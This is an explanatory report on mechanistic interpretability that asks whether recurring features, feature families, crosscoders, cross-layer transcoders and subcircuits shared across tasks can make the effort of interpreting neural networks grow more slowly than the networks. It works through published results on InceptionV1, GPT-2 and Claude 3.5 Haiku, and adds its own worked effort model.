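# Recurring features, shared circuits and higher-level summaries: can they make the effort of interpreting a neural network grow more slowly than the network?

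## The claim that explanations compress, and what it would save

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in many small steps to improve the network's outputs on example data. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and reading the parameters reveals almost nothing about how the network gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover the procedure from the network's internal parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the parameters corresponding to the binary file.

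Interpreting a neural network is slow work, and so far it has produced detailed explanations of small pieces. Any hope of explaining a whole large model depends on saving effort. If the same parts recur, or if a short summary can replace many of them, the effort might grow more slowly than the network. To see what that would require, we first need to know what the parts are.

### Features and superposition

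A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and in many layers each number belongs to one unit, called a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. Features that differ only in the value of some variable, here the orientation, form a feature family.

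Many neurons stand for more than one feature. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and point out that they make a network harder to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

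The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap makes one active feature look like a slight activation of its neighbours, but features that are rarely active are seldom active at the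 same time.

Superposition rules out reading features off the neurons one by one. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has more entries, called latents, than the layer has neurons, and training favours solutions that use only a few at a time. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as finding the true features behind the compressed ones. But a latent is only a candidate for a true feature, because a real language model, unlike the five-feature toy, has no known right answer to check it against.

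### Circuits, and how researchers find them

An explanation has to cover how a network's parts act on one another, as well as list its features. The standard unit for this is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. Researchers describe circuits using units of different sizes. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the largest common unit is the component, which is either an attention head or an MLP block. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, while an MLP block works on each position separately.

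GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". To find out which heads contribute to this prediction, researchers use activation patching: they overwrite some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from another run, and observe how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. Researchers first run the model on the prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt that differs only in the respect of interest, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". Next, they run the second prompt again, but replace the output of one head at one position with the output saved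 from the first run. If the prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary", the saved output carries information about who is giving and who is receiving. They repeat this last run for every head.

The method finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, because whatever the prompts share cancels out. Pasting from the working run into the altered one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs two heads together, restoring only one does not bring it back, and if either head is enough, breaking only one does not stop it.

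Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit for this task backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement that confines a patch's effect to chosen connections. The circuit collects the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including helpers, backups and a couple of heads that make the right answer less likely.

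The usual measure of such an account is faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit or description reproduces the network's behaviour when the rest of the network is replaced or removed. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The gap between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names averaged 3.56 in the full model, and with the circuit alone it was 87% as large.

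That is a good number, but it leaves out a fair amount. Knocking out all the Name Mover Heads lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left their scores 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the whole effect. The analysis covered one simple behaviour in a model with 144 heads, and it left the MLP blocks in place without explaining them.

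Recurrence did help, though. Two heads in the circuit looked like induction heads, a type that earlier work had already described. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Wang and colleagues could check the resemblance with an existing test on repeated sequences of random tokens, rather than having to discover the mechanism from scratch. But in this circuit the heads' output served as a pointer to the position of the first "John", a use the original description did not include, and Wang and colleagues left open how that worked.

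Three quantities in that episode matter for what follows: the effort to understand a new type of mechanism (learning effort), the effort to confirm that an instance belongs to a known type (matching effort), and the instances that fit no known type (the residue).

### The argument as Olah made it

The best-known statement of this hope is *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the third claim universality. If it held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", which researchers could consult for many networks. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models "and hope they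 stop changing every year". The essay also borrows the term motif from systems biology for an abstract wiring pattern that occurs repeatedly. Understanding a motif once is likewise expected to help wherever it occurs.

The evidence for universality was thin. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had shown up in several image networks, and the essay calls this evidence "anecdotal". The chemistry metaphor also assumes that features come from a short list, like the hundred or so elements, which don't increase in number with the size of the sample. The essay leaves to later work whether this is true or whether bigger networks keep adding new features.

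A year later, Olah quantified the gap in *Interpretability*, a topic prompt for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, described in *Curve Circuits* by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. InceptionV1, the network closest to a full explanation, was about 30% done by neuron count. Olah suggested closing the gap by finding additional structure that makes networks simpler to understand. One precedent was the repetition of circuits at different rotations and scales, which can simplify early vision as much as 50-fold.

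He asked only that methods not "explode exponentially" as model size or the complexity of the computation increases. Effort that grows in proportion to the model's size, or even to the square of its size, meets that condition. Yet with proportional growth, covering GPT-3 would take 3.5 million times the labour of *Curve Circuits*. Anyone who expects human researchers to finish the job is therefore relying on sublinear growth, a much stronger condition than the one in the request.

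Researchers break activations down into features because the space of possible activations is far too large to survey. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) considered what to do if there are too many features as well. He answered that features have an organisation of their own, and he called feature families one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models. A big database, similarly, may be understandable despite its many entries because it has a structure. He added that nearly everything in the note was extremely speculative, and that his examples came mostly from vision models because superposition had made similar structure hard to find in language models.

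The database comparison is a good one, but it also shows a limit of the claim. A reader can learn from a table's layout what sort of thing each row holds, but not what row 40,212 holds. An auditor worried about one dangerous entry still has to check the rows themselves.

### Where the saving could come from

"Recurring structure" can refer to several things, each of which could be true without the others. Families and motifs are examples of repetition within a network. A researcher who understands one curve detector needs to know little more than the angle of the next to understand it too. Olah distinguishes this from repetition across separately trained networks, and uses the word "universality" only for the latter. Usage varies, though, and Bereska and Gavves define motifs as patterns that emerge across models and tasks. A network could have a lot of internal repetition and still share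 no parts with another network.

Recurrence across tasks lies somewhere in between. A subcircuit, a part of a circuit that performs one step, may serve several tasks. If the heads that detect a repeated name in one task also do so in another task with quite different sentences, part of the second task's explanation is already available.

How much work recurrence across networks would save depends largely on how closely the copies agree. Bereska and Gavves distinguish two versions of universality. In the strong version, networks trained on similar data and tasks arrive at the same core features and circuits. In the weak version, they arrive at analogous solutions that differ in their details. The strong version would let a researcher check a new network against a catalogue of known features and circuits. Under the weak version, the catalogue would provide good guesses, but the researcher would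 still have to work out the details of each network's solution.

Summarising at a higher level is a different approach because it doesn't require any two parts to be alike. One statement about what a group of features does together replaces many statements about its members. Programmers do not think in machine instructions, as Olah notes, and mathematicians do not work from the axioms, though they can still check a claim at the lower level, with effort. A summary takes little work if nobody checks it against the parts, but a strict check, such as a proof that the summary holds, can be long.

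### What each saving is worth

The calculation below is this report's own illustration and does not appear in any of the works above. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not measurements.

> effort = (types × learning cost) + (instances × matching cost) + (residue × learning cost)

An instance is one part of the network that needs explaining. A type is a mechanism that a researcher learns once and then recognises. The number of types grows as a power of the number of instances, here the square root, so a hundred times as many instances bring ten times as many types. Suppose a network has one million instances and therefore 1,000 types. Learning a type takes 10 hours, and checking an instance against the known types takes one minute. 5% of instances fit no type and need 10 hours each. Learning the types would then take 10,000 hours, matching would take 16,667,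 and explaining the instances that fit no type would take 500,000, for a total of 526,667 hours. Explaining every instance separately, at 10 hours each, would take 10 million hours.

| Hours of work | 1 million instances | 10 million instances | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the types | 10,000 | about 31,600 | 3.2 times |
| Matching instances | 16,667 | 166,667 | 10 times |
| Working through the residue | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 10 times |
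| Total | 526,667 | about 5.2 million | 9.9 times |
| Total without the residue | 26,667 | about 198,000 | 7.4 times |
| No reuse at all | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10 times |

Reuse cuts the work 19-fold but barely slows its growth. Even with reuse, interpreting a network ten times larger takes 9.9 times the effort.

Discussions of scaling tend to blur constant-factor savings with sublinear growth. A constant-factor saving divides the effort by about the same number whatever the size of the network. Growth is sublinear when ten times the model needs less than ten times the effort, at every scale. A ratio of 9.9 technically qualifies, but it gets closer to ten as the network grows, because each instance takes at least 31 minutes on average, one minute for matching plus 30 minutes for its 5% share of a 10-hour job. At one million instances the average is already down to 31.6 minutes. However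 large the network becomes, reuse on these terms can reduce the effort by at most a factor of about 19.4.

Only the effort of learning types grows slowly, by a factor of 3.2 when the network grows tenfold, and this is the part the periodic table analogy concerns. Even if the table were complete, with no new types after the first thousand, the larger network would take 9.8 times as much effort to interpret as the smaller one.

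Removing the residue helps more, lowering the factor to 7.4, but this improvement also fades. The factor rises to 8.9 for the next tenfold increase and 9.6 for the one after that, as the minute spent on each instance comes to account for most of the effort. With a residue of 1%, the factor is still 9.5, and the residue takes more time than all the matching until it falls below one instance in 600. For effort to grow much more slowly than the network, the residue has to become a smaller share of the instances as the network grows, and researchers have to be able to confirm instances in batches rather than one at a time.

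On the same assumptions, if a second network of the same size contained exactly the same 1,000 types, universality would save the researchers the 10,000 hours they spent learning them, about 2% of the total time. If the odd items in the residue also had counterparts in the second network, and each took a minute to recognise, the total would fall to 16,667 hours. On these numbers, most of what universality could save depends on the rare items recurring as well as the common ones, but *Zoom In* presented evidence only for common low-level features.

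The formula is optimistic in some respects. It assumes that matching takes one minute however long the catalogue gets, that a match settles the question (the induction heads in the John-and-Mary circuit suggest it may not), and that interactions between parts take no time to interpret. It also counts instances rather than parameters, and how fast the number of features rises as models grow has to be measured.

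Olah treats automation as a separate path to scale. In the formula, an AI system that does an hour's work for a few cents would lower the learning and matching costs for every item, but it would not change the number of items.

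## Repeated structure inside one network: families, wiring patterns and layers

The clearest case of repetition inside a network is the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, which consists of ten rotated copies with repeated wiring between them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how far the copying goes and how much it shortens an explanation.

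### One rule for a whole family

This is called equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same result as transforming its output: f(g·x) = g·f(x). For the curve detectors, x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the patch before running the network gives approximately the same list as running the network on the original patch and then moving every number one place along. Researchers can test this by rotating patches that make one detector fire and seeing whether the expected neighbour fires instead.

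The weights follow the same pattern. Early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The weight depends on the angle between the two detectors, so rotating both by the same amount leaves it unchanged: W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T is the rotation.

This example uses four early detectors and four later ones, with orientations spaced 90° apart within each set. The numbers below are invented, but the signs for equal and opposite orientations match the real circuit.

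| Early detector | Later, 0° | Later, 90° | Later, 180° | Later, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +5 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 90° | −1 | +5 | −1 | −3 |
| 180° | −3 | −1 | +5 | −1 |
| 270° | −1 | −3 | −1 | +5 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. So one row of four numbers, plus the instruction to shift it, replaces all sixteen. With k orientations, k × k weights reduce to k. In the real network, each entry is a small grid of weights, because a curve detector also takes input from neighbouring positions. These grids rotate along with the detectors.

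Some families vary in two ways. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. With h hues and k orientations there are h × k possible combinations, but only half are distinct, because swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the detector by 180°.

In 2021, Olah cited a simplification of up to 50-fold without deriving it. By the arithmetic above, the saving equals the size of the family, so a 50-fold saving would take a family of about fifty, such as ten orientations at five scales. The ten curve detectors give a factor of ten. Fifty is best read as the upper end of the range in early vision, and certainly not as a figure for whole networks.

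The rule is also only approximate. Some families are missing members, and Olah and colleagues warn that one unit may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which anyone relying on the rule would miss. Researchers also have to find the families first, which took Olah and colleagues a lot of close study of neurons.

Some evidence suggests that the researchers were not just seeing patterns they hoped for. They trained a new network in which half the neurons were built as sets of 16 rotated copies. If curve detectors really are a rotated family, such a network should learn them too. It did, and it also learned counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary, divot and oriented-fur detectors. The network's accuracy was very poor, however, because nobody had tuned it.

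### Does the saving grow with the network?

How much families save in a bigger network depends on whether the extra features form new families or join existing ones. Suppose a layer of 1,000 features, in 100 families of ten, feeds another layer like it. There are a million weights between them, but each of the 10,000 pairs of families needs only ten numbers, so 100,000 numbers describe all the weights, a tenfold saving. If both layers become ten times wider and the new features form new families of ten, there are 100 million weights and 10 million numbers, and the saving is still tenfold. If the new features instead expand the existing 100 families to a hundred members each, one million numbers are enough, and the saving is a hundredfold.

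The second case would change how effort grows, but what researchers have seen in InceptionV1 looks more like the first. Rotated copies are common in the early layers. In the middle layers they become less prominent and mirror-image pairs take their place, such as dog snouts pointing left and right. A family of two only halves the work. Other variations also occur, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, but nobody has shown that such families get larger as networks do. Families based on orientation or hue are also limited in size, because only so many values are worth telling apart.

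*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to measure a trained network's equivariance, or how closely it respects symmetries such as shifts and rotations. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. That would help interpretation, because a more exact symmetry leaves fewer exceptions. But it does not show that families gain members, because a network can respond consistently to rotated images without containing rotated copies of its neurons.

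One symmetry does save more work as the image gets larger. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a researcher studies one curve detector instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. But designers built that symmetry into the architecture, and the parameter count already reflects it. It makes a network of a given size easier to interpret and doesn't offset the growth in parameters from one model to the next.

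### Other patterns from the Circuits articles

The Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1 from 2020 and 2021, described several more patterns. One was the union over cases. For example, InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and a later unit combines them to detect dog heads in either pose. The two detectors' weights are mirror images, so a researcher who has worked out one can predict the other, which again roughly halves the work.

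Some image networks split their layers into parallel branches, and similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, which is called branch specialisation. This could reduce the effort of interpretation in a different way, because an auditor might be able to skip whole regions of a network. Olah imagined finding that the neurons responsible for social reasoning made up only 0.1% of a model. If the relevant region stayed small as models grew, the effort could grow very slowly.

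The example was fictional, however. According to Olah's later note, the real effect depends on branches the designers built in, and it breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. But a small experiment found a similar arrangement in a network without branches, where the pattern of connections placed related neurons near one another. Superposition hides such structure in language models partly because features interfere least when unrelated ones share neurons.

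A third pattern, weight banding, appears as horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layers of some image networks. It is a feature of large-scale layout, and knowing about it does not shorten the explanation of any particular circuit.

### Induction heads, step by step

Language models have their own recurring parts, and the best known is the induction head, which already appeared in the John-and-Mary circuit. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the next word should be "Sally".

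An attention head chooses which earlier positions to attend to by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier one. It then copies information from the positions where the two match. Induction uses two heads in sequence. In an early layer, a previous-token head working at the first "Sally" attends one position back and records there that the preceding word was "Aunt". In a later layer, the induction head working at the final "Aunt" forms a query that matches positions whose preceding word was "Aunt". The key at the first "Sally" matches, so the head attends there, copies "Sally" and raises its probability as the next word. Induction needs at least two layers because the record must exist before the second head can use it.

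The same explanation covers every pair of words, not just "Aunt" and "Sally", so it is far shorter than a list of pairs. Olah notes that the heads matter enough to leave a visible bump in the curve of a model's error during training.

The number of attention heads also grows more slowly than the network. From GPT-2 small to GPT-3 it rose 64-fold, to 9,216, while the number of parameters rose about 1,400-fold. If naming each head's job explained a model, effort would grow far more slowly than size, but it doesn't, because whole components play many unrelated roles on different texts. Researchers therefore moved to smaller units such as latents, which are much more numerous.

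### Feature families in language models

Language models contain families too. Olah cites neurons that respond to a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular language, and describes them as a simple family with two variables, "token X in language Y". If a model had such a feature for 10,000 tokens in each of 50 languages, one sentence would describe half a million features. One description covers the curve detectors in the same way, but a new language or a larger vocabulary can always add members to the token family.

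Arithmetic gives a more detailed example. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 and plotted which pairs of numbers activated each latent in a learned dictionary. The latents fell into recognisable kinds. Some responded to one of the two numbers, others worked like cells in a lookup table, responding, for example, when the last digits were 6 and 9, and others represented properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. The connections also made sense, with latents that promote an answer ending in 5 receiving input from the 6-and-9 latents, the 7-and-8 latents and so on. The familiar rule for adding last digits covers all 55 possible pairs.

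But some latents didn't fit the pattern, including one that promoted "simple numbers", meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few oddities such as 360. The researchers had also made many mistakes when they first labelled the latents from samples of ordinary text. For instance, they mistook a 6-and-9 latent for one that represented sums ending in 5. They discovered these errors using the complete grid of sums. There is no such grid for politeness or refusal, and they expected the mistakes there to be worse.

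A family can also be a continuous curve instead of a list. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work on addition Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Remainders after division by 10 fit naturally on a circle, like hours on a clock face. An explanation can then describe one circle and an angle, whereas a sparse dictionary would split the circle into many separate latents and inflate the count. However, latents for numbers beginning with 9 or 95 can't be described in terms of the circle.

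So far, researchers have mostly not found a simple rule for the weights *between* families in language models, like the one for curve detectors. Ameisen and colleagues found one for addition by looking only at latents active on that narrow task. In general, they found the connections between latents rather hard to understand, in part because superposition creates spurious weights between unrelated features.

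### One feature at many layers

Language models also contain repeated structure because of their architecture. A transformer's layers all read from and add to a shared running total called the residual stream. Once a layer has written a feature into the stream, the feature can stay there for many layers. Researchers who train a separate SAE on each of those layers will find the same feature each time and count it more than once.

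*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and the network combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. SAEs trained separately on each layer would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features and many causal arrows, most of them linking a feature to itself in the next layer. An ideal description would list three features and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

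Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) studied such persistence in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained a single SAE on the activations of every layer, mainly in the Pythia family of small open language models, and expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many layers, but for any single token a latent was often active at only one. In larger models, latents were active at more layers at once, and the activations of neighbouring layers were also more alike.

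Their method treats a feature as the same only if it keeps the same direction from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift substantially, even where a feature remains strong, which may be why a single SAE missed so much of the persistence across layers. One could instead train a separate SAE for each layer and match their latents afterwards, but Lindsey and colleagues thought this might be difficult because SAE training is partly random.

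### Crosscoders: one entry for several layers

A crosscoder does the matching during training. It is an SAE that takes in several layers together and rebuilds all of them from one list of latents. It can also take in layers from two different models, as a way of comparing them. In formulas, with aₗ(x) for the activations of layer l on input x:

> fᵢ(x) = ReLU( Σₗ eₗ,ᵢ · aₗ(x) + bᵢ )
>
> âₗ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dₗ,ᵢ + cₗ
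>
> loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − âₗ(x)‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₗ ‖dₗ,ᵢ‖

The first line computes how active latent i is by summing evidence from all layers. Each eₗ,ᵢ is a learned direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line reconstructs each layer, where dₗ,ᵢ is the direction in which latent i contributes to layer l. The constants bᵢ and cₗ are learned offsets. The loss adds the reconstruction errors to a penalty on active latents, which keeps the description sparse. Because all layers share the activation fᵢ, a single latent can represent a feature that persists across layers, and because each layer has its own dₗ,ᵢ, the feature's direction can change from layer to layer.

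Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model, in work they called preliminary. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers contain a lot of duplicated structure. With the same amount of computation it did worse, and when both used a lot of computation, it needed about twice as much as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Using more machine time to save human reading time could still be worthwhile. Most latents peaked at one layer and faded on either side, some abruptly and others over much of the network, so the test did not show anything as neat as 13 features becoming three.

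A later test found less sharing. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small language models. The lengths of the output directions suggested that each latent was spread over more than seven of the eight layers. They then deleted the input from one layer at a time and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They divided the sum of the changes by the largest one, which gives 1 if a latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. This ratio averaged about 2.

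They take this as a failure, but the measure alone doesn't establish that. Detecting a persistent feature could require only one layer even if the feature appears in all eight, as we would expect from an economical description. Their other results are stronger evidence of failure. The standard crosscoder rebuilt the activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models, and its squared error was about twice as large in the worst case, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder's latents were also worse at picking out things like topics and programming languages in three of the four models.

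The paper's own variant ties the layers' weights together and randomly hides some layers during training. This cut the error by a quarter to a half and about doubled the average measure of spread. However, the test for spread deletes layers, which is nearly the same as hiding them, so the doubling partly reflects what the variant was trained to do. On Gemma 2 2B, the error was still about 30% higher than with separate SAEs, and each result comes from a single training run.

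Even a perfect crosscoder could reduce the number of features by at most a factor equal to the number of layers, because a feature can have at most one copy per layer. From GPT-2 small to GPT-3, the number of layers rose eightfold, to 96. If the number of per-layer features had risen 1,400-fold along with the parameters, and a crosscoder merged every feature across all the layers of each model, the count would still have risen about 175-fold. Merging can therefore slow the growth by more than a constant factor, but the maximum reduction grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

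### Cross-layer transcoders and the steps they skip

A list of features is not yet an account of how they interact. For that, Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is trained to imitate what an MLP block does: it takes the block's input and predicts its output by way of sparse latents. In the cross-layer version, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer l is the sum of contributions from every latent at layer l or earlier, and the loss has two parts:

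> loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh( c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ )

Here yₗ is the real MLP output at layer l, ŷₗ is the predicted output, aᵢ is the activation of latent i, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of that latent's output directions. The researchers choose the values of λ and c. They then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and build an attribution graph, which traces how the latents affect one another on a given prompt.

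Cross-layer transcoders do make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the whole chain with latents at the first layer. In an example graph for a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders.

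However, fidelity suffers. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence, so easy cases do not inflate the figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million latents left a reconstruction error of about 22%. To make the graph for a prompt match the model exactly, the researchers add what is missing as error nodes, which have an effect but no explanation. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

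The method also doesn't explain attention, because it takes the positions each head attends to as given. On the "Aunt Sally" text, it shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but leaves out the match on "Aunt" that makes induction work. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a regression from earlier methods.

The more troubling objection is that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs by a mechanism the network does not use. Suppose A produces B at one layer of the network, and B produces C at the next. A faithful transcoder would have one latent that responds to A and writes B, and another that responds to B and writes C. But a single latent could respond to A and write B at the first layer and C at the second. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the graph would not show that B produces C.

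The shortcut lowers the penalty in the loss. If each output direction has length 1, two latents with one direction each have a combined length of 2, while one latent with both directions has a length of √2, or about 1.4. Over ten layers, the combined length is 10 for separate latents and about 3.2 for a single latent. The tanh function levels off at high values, so adding directions to a strongly active latent raises the penalty even less. The crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths layer by layer, so the shortcut neither lowers nor raises it.

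*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small network that computes a logical formula by a known method. The cross-layer transcoder represented the network's multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps that gave the right answers. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real language models. The method a real model uses is not known, so it can't be used to check which mechanism is right.

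The method's developers recognize problems of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the causal account from a crosscoder probably differs from that of the underlying model, but thought the gain in simplicity might well be worth it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the Copenhagen graph does not show a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original network by suppressing or boosting a latent's direction and checking whether the later effects match the prediction.

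These tests give the graphs some support. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When the researchers applied the same disturbance to the original network and to its substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Many of the checks on individual circuits were also coarse, because the researchers changed several latents together and chose the layer that gave the largest effect.

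The tests are weakest at detecting a skipped step. If A affects C through B in the original network but the transcoder skips B, its graph contains no B to suppress, and suppressing A will still change C as the graph predicts. To catch the omission, a researcher has to disturb the original network between A and C, which requires already suspecting that a step is missing.

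## Subcircuits that serve several tasks

Nobody can list all the tasks a language model performs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick pointed out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) that if every task had its own circuit, a full set of circuits would be no more useful to researchers than the model itself. Researchers would have less to interpret if tasks shared subcircuits.

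### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues took the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small, which continues the John-and-Mary sentence with "Mary", and looked for its parts in the Colored Objects task. A prompt in this task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. The prompt begins with a similar question and its answer so that the model replies with a colour.

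GPT-2 small was bad at this, so they moved to GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, and repeated the path patching for the names task there. They found the same classes of heads. In GPT-2 small, the heads that work against the others lower the score of the right name, but in GPT-2 Medium a single head of this kind lowers the score of the wrong name, and it had the largest effect of any head on the result. So a larger model of the same design needed a fresh analysis even for the same task.

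The two tasks turned out to have similar steps:

| Step | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | "John" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs in the list and in the question |
| Carry the result to the end of the prompt | Inhibition heads mark "John" as a name to ignore | Content-gatherer heads mark the pencil as the object to look for |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

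The middle step differs. Merullo and colleagues tested their account of it by stopping the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy unchanged.

Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage of the patching as part of a circuit. By that rule, the two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of these (78%) appear in both. Three inhibition heads and the head that lowers the wrong name are only in the names circuit, and three content-gatherer heads are only in the colours circuit. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

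GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the head that lowers wrong answers to attend only to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

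This intervention couldn't be used to repair the model, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads' attention to them. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since the head that suppresses wrong answers lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting that head alone brought accuracy to 78.1%.

Redirecting only the three inhibition heads brought accuracy to 81.5%. As expected from the names circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works on prompts very unlike the ones on which Wang and colleagues discovered it, even though the model makes poor use of it there.

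If some heads appear in every circuit, any two tasks will share them, so a comparison with a dissimilar task is important. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Merullo and colleagues report that the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small shares essentially nothing with the names circuit. In GPT-2 Medium the circuits overlapped a little. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, 3 also belong to the names circuit and 4 to the colours circuit, and most of these are induction heads. A circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components, all mover heads, with both the names and colours circuits. Copying seems to be a general-purpose step, but most of each new circuit still needed its own explanation.

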